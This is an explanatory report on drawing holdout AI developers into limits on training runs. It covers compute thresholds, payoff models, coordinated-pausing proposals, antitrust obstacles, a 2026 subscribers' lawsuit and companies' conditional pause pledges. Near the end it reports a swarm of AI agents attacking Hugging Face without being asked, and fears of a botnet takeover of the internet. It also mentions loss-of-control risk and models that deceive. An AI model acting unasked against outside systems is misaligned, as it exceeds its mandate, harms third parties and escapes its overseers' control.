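# Bringing holdout developers into limits on AI training runs

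## Why a developer stays out of a limit on training runs

A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer's computers feed it text or images in small batches, measure how far its predictions are from the real data, and adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, repeats this process over trillions of words. In the shorter stages that follow, called post-training, the developer trains the model on chosen examples and tasks until it works as an assistant or a programmer.

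A training limit is any agreed or legal bound on AI training runs. It may cap the computation used to train a single model or the capability a model shows in tests, or it may stop large runs for a stated time. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, which would be subject to such limits, had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They also held that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. Yet a limit protects little if a strong developer stays outside it. A holdout is a company or state that can carry out large training runs but refuses to join a limit, and what might bring it in depends on why it refuses.

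### What a limit counts, and what it misses

Large training runs are easier for lawmakers to restrict than research, sales of finished models or the ways people use them, because so few organisations can carry one out. A frontier run occupies many thousands of scarce, specialised chips for weeks or months, and a data centre full of them uses so much electricity that its owner would struggle to hide it. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) bases its proposal for a global pause on these facts. It points to a highly centralised supply chain for AI chips, and lists energy monitoring, data-centre inspections and chip tracking among the ways to detect a forbidden run.

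PauseAI also grants that this advantage will shrink. Better hardware and training methods keep lowering the cost of a given model, and the group expects that a potentially superintelligent one could eventually cost only a few thousand dollars. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post that introduces a paper on verification, asks whether every policy has a breakdown point, a run size below which nobody can enforce it.

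The computation in a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP threshold limits the total number of these operations in a training run. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling both figures raises the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

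PauseAI's limit falls between those two runs, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, sets its limit ten times lower. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a separate ban on post-training above 10²³. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but it allows runs above that threshold and requires their developers to meet duties such as evaluating the model.

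The case for using compute to trigger scrutiny is much stronger than the case for using it to prohibit training runs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives ease of use as the main reason laws rely on compute thresholds, which identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that use but argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may proceed, because capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute is an even less direct one. A treaty that bans runs above a FLOP threshold gives compute that role. The best defence of such a treaty is that rivals need a quantity they can check before a dangerous model exists, and a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test.

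Most of the gaps in a FLOP threshold are ways to get more out of the same number of operations. Researchers find better algorithms and select better data. They can also let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. MIRI lists algorithmic progress before an agreement takes effect, and the strength of existing models, among the considerations behind its figures. A potential holdout will notice these gaps too, since a rival could stay under the limit and keep improving its models.

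### Four reasons to refuse

A developer may stay out of a limit to free ride, which means sharing in the safety that others' restraint gives everyone while continuing to advance. If the danger is a loss of control over a very capable system, each rival project that stops makes the holdout safer, and the holdout gains ground on those rivals in the meantime. People suspect this motive most readily, but it is only one of four, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

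A company or state may want the limit but refuse to join because it doubts that others will comply. PauseAI says that nobody can expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage on a long pause that others do not share. According to a Fudan University page on Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially and does not achieve its wider safety aims. Verification addresses this doubt by letting one party establish whether another is keeping to the limit. A conditional commitment also addresses it, because the promise binds a party only while named others show the same restraint, so the party does not have to keep holding back alone. An entry-into-force rule gives similar protection at the start by setting which parties, or how many, must join before the agreement binds anyone.

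Assurance that rivals will stop won't persuade a holdout that expects to gain by racing alone. It can even make the holdout less willing to join, since a solitary run is worth most to a developer that is certain its rivals will stop. A company stands to gain a market, while a state may gain security. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus the product of its opponent's capability and a rivalry coefficient. Any country that pauses alone loses security by this measure. But the formula has no term for safety, so the paper's conclusion that everyone races follows almost directly from that definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) does account for the danger, but still suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

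Members of an agreement can reduce this temptation by making it less rewarding to race alone. They can impose a non-party restriction, which is a ban on selling certain goods to outsiders or buying goods from them. They can also shorten the time a developer spends racing alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification also lowers the expected value of breaking the agreement, because it makes a large secret lead harder to build. Members can also offer rewards. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) studied both penalties and rewards with evolutionary game theory, a method that follows which strategies spread through a population of competitors. The competitors it modeled were development teams that either take safety precautions or skip them.

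A developer that is behind objects that the limit may keep it there. That depends on whether the limit is a freeze in place, which stops each developer where it stands, or a level cap, which sets the same absolute level for all and lets those below it catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that critics of government intervention have warned it could mainly protect incumbent companies and their profits. Being behind may also change how a developer weighs danger. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), being behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. The fitting remedy is accommodation, a concession that makes joining less burdensome for the holdout, such as money, delay, an exemption or permitted modernisation.

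Finally, the holdout may reject the claim of danger. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described an open split among company leaders in August 2026 over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. A company that believes in spreading it will see the limit itself as the hazard, so even perfect inspections would not persuade it to join. New evidence might change its mind. If not, the parties can still agree on what would count as evidence. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes pledges of the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place", with development delayed if the mitigations are not ready. Its main example is a model able to coach a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. People who expect that capability soon get protection from the pledge, while those who think it will never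 arrive expect to have to do little more than run the tests. The tests are the weak point because, as Carnegie Endowment concedes, evaluators can never fully rule out a capability, since different prompts, further training or extra tools may bring it out later.

Holdouts have reason to give the most respectable motive instead of their real one. A company that wants to win the race can say that it distrusts its rivals, and a state can say that it sees no danger when it actually distrusts its rivals. A rough test is to address the stated objection and see whether the holdout joins. If a holdout that complained of cheating gets inspections and still refuses, fear of cheating was probably not its reason.

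### An illustrative payoff table

A small calculation shows how trust, detection and penalties interact. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Two equal developers, which may be companies or states, each choose whether to hold back or race. Racing means either openly refusing the limit or secretly breaking it. The table shows one developer's payoff.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
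|---|---|---|
| This developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This developer races | 4 | 2 |

Both developers prefer mutual restraint (3) to a mutual race (2), but each would most like to race alone and least like to hold back alone. Game theorists call this ordering a prisoner's dilemma, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, uses the same label for capability races.

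Let p be the chance that the other side keeps the limit. A developer that joins and holds back gets 3 if the other side does the same and nothing if it races, so its expected payoff is 3p. A developer that races gets 4 if the other side keeps the limit and 2 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. The two payoffs would be equal only if p were 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Racing therefore always has the higher expected payoff, even for a developer that is certain that its rival will keep the limit.

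A clause could end the limit when someone finds a breach, after which both sides race. A lone racer then collects 4 until the breach is found and 2 afterward, while the developer that held back collects 0 and then 2. If detection is fast and the racer is alone for a quarter of the period, it gets ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2 = 2.5, and the developer that held back gets 1.5. If detection is slow and the racer is alone for three quarters of the period, the payoffs are 3.5 and 0.5.

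| Arrangement | Expected from holding back | Expected from racing | Joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 3p | 2 + 2p | never |
| Clause, fast detection | 1.5 + 1.5p | 2 + 0.5p | from p = 0.5 |
| Clause, slow detection | 0.5 + 2.5p | 2 + 1.5p | never |
| Clause, slow detection, penalty of 1.5 on a lone racer | 0.5 + 2.5p | 2 | from p = 0.6 |

The table rests on the rule that holding back beats racing by p − 2f, where f is the share of the period during which a lone racer goes unnoticed. Joining is therefore worthwhile once p is at least 2f. If detection comes more than halfway through the period, the agreement fails even between developers who trust each other completely. A penalty of size q on the lone racer lowers the threshold for p to 2f/(1 + q), so a penalty of 1.5 brings it down to 0.6 in the slow-detection case. Accommodation, in the form of a benefit of 0.9 to whoever holds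 back, also brings it down to 0.6. The members have to provide the benefit every time, whereas a penalty that deters racing is little burden to them, provided the holdout believes they would impose it.

Even in the favourable rows, developers may not hold back. With the clause and fast detection, a developer does best to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, which is how *GT-HarmBench* classifies the adoption of safe practices. Two developers that each put p at 0.4 will both race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right. An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds the same dependence on trust in a fuller model, in which each company suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium (where neither company gains by changing its strategy alone) ends in disaster.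 With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and an endless race are both equilibria. With high trust, an endless race between two rational companies becomes very unlikely.

### More developers, other beliefs, longer dealings

The table has two players. With more players, p is the chance that all the others comply, and it falls quickly as their number grows. If five rivals each keep the limit with probability 0.9, independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.59. That is above the threshold of 0.5 under fast detection but just below the threshold of 0.6 in the last row. Splitting an industry into more firms also shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment expects the number of developers to grow because any given capability gets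 cheaper to produce. However, weak outsiders may do little harm, so a limit among the strongest developers can survive a holdout that has few chips.

The table also assumes that both sides have the same payoffs. Suppose instead that a holdout rejects the danger and values mutual restraint at 1.5, less than a mutual race, while its other payoffs stay the same. With fast detection and the clause, holding back now brings it 1.5 whatever the other side does, and racing always brings at least 2, so no amount of trust would lead it to hold back. A penalty of 1.5 on lone racing would, once p reaches 0.5. Members can therefore, in principle, bring in such a holdout without convincing it that the danger is real.

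The level of risk at which restraint becomes attractive to a developer differs between models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who always choose the safe action expect a total of 59, while two who never do expect 68 before allowing for the chance that accumulated risk wipes out their winnings. The unsafe pair does worse only when that chance is above about 13 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint also requires enough risk. Two companies choose their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes more likely as the leading AI model gets further ahead of safety research. Let g be the pace of safety research as a fraction of full development speed, α how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress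 lowers it. Lasting mutual restraint is impossible when the effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and unrestrained racing stops being an equilibrium only above (1 − g)α. Between the two values either outcome can hold, and stronger rivalry (a larger β) widens that range.

In one of their computed cases in this range, a leading company that slows down against a rival intent on racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down reduces its earnings by less than two per cent, but that is enough to make the company race.

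Developers also meet more than once, which a single table cannot show. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat that any departure from restraint will trigger a a permanent race sustains restraint whenever both companies prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The threat weakens if companies can hide internal models until release, because a company that cheats builds a lasting lead before anyone reacts. At intermediate risk, restraint then survives only if the delay before others react is short enough. The paper suggests that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, could shorten or remove this delay.

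Unequal positions complicate the decision to join, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures for two countries. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both countries keep accumulating chips during an agreed pause, so a secret programme that the follower starts two years into the pause would catch up in 5.7 months, even though the visible gap has not changed. Under the rough rule above, a three-month detection delay is a quarter of the original 12 months, so joining requires p of 0.5. The same delay is more than half of 5.7 months, so joining is no longer worthwhile at any level of trust. In Gan's own game, which also charges each country for monitoring, voluntary cooperation lasts 18.9 months. It lasts at least 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved, and never begins if the cost is doubled.

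How long cooperation lasts also depends on how much control each country would win in an open race. Gan's figure of 18.9 months assumes that the leader and follower would split control evenly. If the leader would take 55 per cent, cooperation ends at month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it ends before month three. The weaker country is more tempted to break the agreement, even though it expects to lose the race, because in this game a pause preserves each side's share of control. With a smaller share, it has less to protect by keeping the agreement and more to win by breaking it.

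## The 2023 plan for companies to pause together

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the laboratories' inability to trust one another to follow. The letter created no way to check whether a laboratory had stopped and no penalty for continuing. Whoever stopped first would have had the worst outcome, holding back while the others raced.

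Six months later, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers carry on as usual until a test showed that one of their models had a dangerous ability, and that all of them then stop work on similar models. A company that doubts the danger can accept this more easily than an immediate halt, because it doesn't expect to have to pause. However, it would also have to stop if a test found such an ability in a rival's model.

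### From a failed test to the resumption of work

The plan starts with dangerous-capability evaluations, in which an evaluator tries to get a model to do something harmful, such as manipulating people, finding security holes in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. A model fails if it does this too well. Only frontier models, those close to or beyond the best existing ones, have to take the tests. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for failure because a pause is so disruptive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model, and they don't specify what the threshold should be.

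When a model fails a test, its developer stops training it and delays other scheduled training runs. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and withholds related research. It can't restrict access to a model that anyone can download, so Alaga and Schuett would have participants stop releasing frontier models for download. A company whose strategy depends on open release would therefore have to change its strategy when it joined, before any model had failed.

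Next, the other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models. They may hear of it from the company whose model failed, a public notice or an intermediary. Models could count as similar because of their design, size, training data or amount of computation. Alaga and Schuett leave that choice to later research, so a company asked to join in 2023 could not have worked out which of its projects a rival's failure would stop.

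During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, protects it against theft and investigates why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer through further training and prepares controls such as a staged release. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold for failure. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume earlier than the one whose model failed, so it matters who decides when to resume.

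The plan is better for companies that are behind than a freeze in place would be. Because the pause covers only models similar to the one that failed, a company with much weaker models could keep working until it approached that model's level, much as it could under a level cap. Alaga and Schuett recognise that the plan is open to abuse. A company that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, while a leader might raise a false alarm to delay its competitors. They suggest transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers as safeguards.

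Alaga and Schuett cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous ones. But Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign a contract to do this.

### Four versions, from public pressure to law

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the plan, which differ mainly in who has authority over the companies.

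| Version | Who runs the tests | What holds a company to the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
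| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator, through fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing puts almost no constraint on a reluctant company, which decides for itself whether to pause and for how long. The public expects it to publish test results before it releases a model, so that outsiders can raise concerns, and it risks bad publicity if it refuses to pause. Even a company that runs no tests may come under pressure once several others have paused. But public attention fades, and Alaga and Schuett accept that money, prestige or national interest may outweigh this pressure when the stakes are high. They also accept that one developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm, and they would prefer any of the other versions of the plan.

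A pausing agreement offers a reluctant company a binding promise that its rivals will stop too, which the open letter could not. The companies sign a contract to have their models tested, report failures to each other and pause together, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. In many jurisdictions it is hard to force a party to keep such a promise, so a company could continue working and pay the penalty instead. Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties tied to revenue, large enough to make a breach prohibitively expensive. These would deter cheating among members, but they would also give a hesitant company another reason not to sign, since only members would face them.

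The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, could instead make joining the pause a condition of membership. Exclusion would be a weak threat unless membership offered something the holdout needed. Cloud companies could do more by writing pauses into their terms of service and restricting customers' computing power during a pause. That could stop a holdout that rents its chips, but not one that owns its data centres.

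With a shared auditor, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside organisation. The auditor tests every company's models in the same way, tells the other companies when one fails, and gives permission to resume. A company that distrusts its rivals no longer has to rely on their reports or show them its technical secrets. The auditor's access to the models should also expose cheating sooner. In the payoff table, whether joining was worthwhile depended on how quickly cheating was detected.

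One objection to a shared auditor is that it could halt work worth billions of dollars on a partly subjective judgement. Alaga and Schuett say companies might accept this only if they trusted the auditor, thought the tests objective enough and saw their main competitors take part, and perhaps not even then. The last condition could be met by a rule that the agreement takes effect only once those competitors, listed by name, have joined. Letting each company choose its own auditor would make joining easier, but the auditors would struggle to agree on what counts as a failure. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. It would have no more power over companies that haven't joined than the pausing agreement itself has.

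A legal requirement binds a holdout without its consent, and it binds the holdout's domestic competitors too. A regulator can investigate a company that skips the tests, fine it and decide when it may resume. The holdout can still lobby for weaker rules, and Alaga and Schuett warn that legislation may come too slowly.

A court order could have a similar effect. In November 2026, nonprofit groups asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Neither route would do much to restrain a company abroad. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing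 that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. These include price-fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce, develop or sell. Felstead warns that a joint pause could count as an output restriction, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

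That classification is likely enough to worry a company's lawyers, but it isn't certain. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts "ordinarily" condemn output limits per se. The Court still applied the rule of reason there because college teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some restraints. AI companies would struggle to make that argument because they can build models without agreeing on anything.

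The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead allows that judges might be more charitable towards AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But a company would find out only after years of litigation, and would face triple damages if it lost, as well as further suits from customers and state attorneys general.

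The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead sees the most risk in a formal pausing agreement and little in voluntary pausing, because a company that decides alone has made no agreement. He finds a shared auditor easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. A statute would largely remove the problem, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

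Alaga and Schuett suggest ways for companies to lower the antitrust risk without a statute. Each company could announce its own commitment without discussing it with the others. A company that finds a dangerous capability could report it without mentioning plans to pause or urging others to pause, and an auditor could pass on the report. They give similar advice for the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

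Each of these precautions removes some of the assurance that a hesitant company wants. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection make a pause work, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

### The subscribers' suit

A court now has a version of this question before it. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the United States. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) gives the filing date as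 18 September.

The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite a July 2026 statement as earlier evidence of coordination. In it, senior employees of several laboratories described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone and called for government support for a global effort. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

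The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and most of the conduct they describe took place in public. The companies can argue that each only stated an opinion, and the plaintiffs can answer that a proposal followed within hours by three acceptances is an agreement, whether or not anyone signed it. A ruling for the plaintiffs on this point would make it risky for any company to say publicly that it will slow down if named rivals do.

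The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator rather than a court decides the dispute. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether the four companies broke the law. Suits by AI users can also fail early. A federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users against Microsoft, though that claim concerned OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

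### Guidance, waivers and exemptions

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). In his essay, Amodei asked only for a narrow government waiver for certain conversations about safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety assurances.

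Officials have been unreceptive to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports his remark and two other responses. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

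The two agencies have also opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and the Justice Department is reportedly considering an update. In the meantime, a company can ask the department for a business review, in which officials state whether they currently expect to challenge a proposed arrangement. Woodward has suggested a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. That statement reassured companies about sharing technical information on threats, but as Mondaq notes, it does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

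Existing legislation helps only in part. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and damages are limited for ventures that notify the government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the Act's protection for slowdown agreements as partial, and a promise to do less research fits awkwardly under a law that encourages joint research. The need for special protection was still being debated in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on 17 November 2026.

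Favorable guidance would reduce the risk of federal prosecution, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue, so the guidance would not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

### Does the law keep holdouts out?

In the payoff table, when detection was slow, joining became worthwhile only if members penalized a lone racer or rewarded a developer that held back. American companies would run a serious legal risk if they arranged either among themselves. Alaga and Schuett advise developers not to retaliate against those who don't take part. If several AI companies agreed to deny a holdout chips or cloud services, the holdout could sue them for an illegal boycott. A cloud company that cut off a customer entirely on its own initiative would face less legal risk because it had made no agreement, but it would lose the business without knowing whether its competitors would do the same.

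Side payments could also violate antitrust law, because a company that pays a competitor to delay a product is paying to reduce competition, whatever its motive. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug maker can violate antitrust law by making a large payment to a potential rival to stay off the market for a time. The Court required such payments to be judged under the rule of reason, so a payment to an AI holdout might be found lawful, but few companies would offer one with that legal uncertainty.

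Antitrust law therefore obstructs recruitment in principle, but there is much less evidence that it has kept any particular company out. In 2023 every laboratory was legally free to pause on its own, and none did. Alaga and Schuett doubted that companies would sign a binding agreement even if antitrust law were not a problem. A company that prefers to race can also cite its lawyers' caution as a respectable reason for refusing.

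The prohibition on jointly punishing non-members also protects outsiders with legitimate objections. Smaller developers already complain that a slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage, and joint punishment would let those leaders remove competitors in the name of safety. Payments are less threatening to the company that receives them, although customers may still lose a product they would have bought.

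Unlike companies, governments can use both tools. Congress could fine a developer that ignored a limit or compensate one harmed by it, and a statute would bind domestic holdouts whether or not they agreed. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies may lobby for it together, since American law generally protects joint appeals to government. Even the subscribers suing them do not object to such lobbying, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

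## Anthropic's and OpenAI's offers to slow down, 2018 to 2026

No group of AI companies adopted the joint pause that Alaga and Schuett designed in 2023. But Anthropic and OpenAI each published promises of restraint between 2018 and 2026, most of which depended on what their rivals did. Such a promise will reassure rivals only if they can tell whether the company is keeping it and the company can't easily get out of it.

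### Helping a rival to finish first

OpenAI made its first promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It feared that late-stage work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to later agreements, but suggested that the promise might apply once the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

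In theory, this promise lets the leader be more careful, because a leader that expects its closest pursuer to help rather than overtake it loses little by testing for an extra month. However, OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success, so no rival could count on the help. The promise also required nothing of OpenAI while it was ahead.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited this promise as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The new principles it issued in April 2026 did not mention stepping aside for a rival, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The promise was still on OpenAI's charter page on 24 June, so the company had not formally withdrawn it. But by November its leaders were writing that developers must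 continue to compete commercially and nationally, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop competing.

### Promises with a way out

Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it became able to build such models before the safeguards were ready. The promise did not depend on rivals doing the same. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition rules out a pause in most situations where Anthropic would lose ground by pausing, since Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

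OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already said in their safety policies that their safeguards could depend on what rivals did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm the release, announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether others in the industry adopted similar ones.

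Clauses like these let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI limits this by requiring itself to stay stricter than the rival. The clauses mainly concern the safeguards around a dangerous model, so they would do little to slow a rival that trains larger models and keeps them in-house.

Companies also revise these policies often, and some supporters of the policies think they should. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to an early version of a product, which a company tries out and improves as it finds problems, and argued that rigorous, fully justified rules could take decades to develop. Frequent revision is a reasonable way to develop safety practices, but it gives competitors little assurance. A rival that had held back in 2023 because Anthropic promised to pause would have lost that assurance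 29 months later, without Anthropic breaking any agreement.

### Amodei's three steps

In January 2026, the blogger thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* reviewed an essay in which Amodei still held that other developers would go ahead whatever one company did. On 4 June, Anthropic took a different position in *When AI Builds Itself*. It warned that within two years AI might design, train and improve its own successors with less and less human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. It called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, and was willing to do the same if others did. Fudan University pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

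That month, Amodei also called for a law requiring qualified outsiders to test every frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The law would let a government agency block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as American aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would control which models reach the public without limiting how fast companies train new ones.

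By 12 September Amodei wanted to limit the speed as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

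He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

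Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the second and third depend on others. In September it promised to let outsiders see whether it slowed down, but did not yet promise to slow down. Amodei also made clear that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe, and having outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought even a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning is a reply to the common objection that pauses merely postpone the danger. It also makes the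 length of a slowdown depend on how fast safety research goes, which a rival can't easily check.

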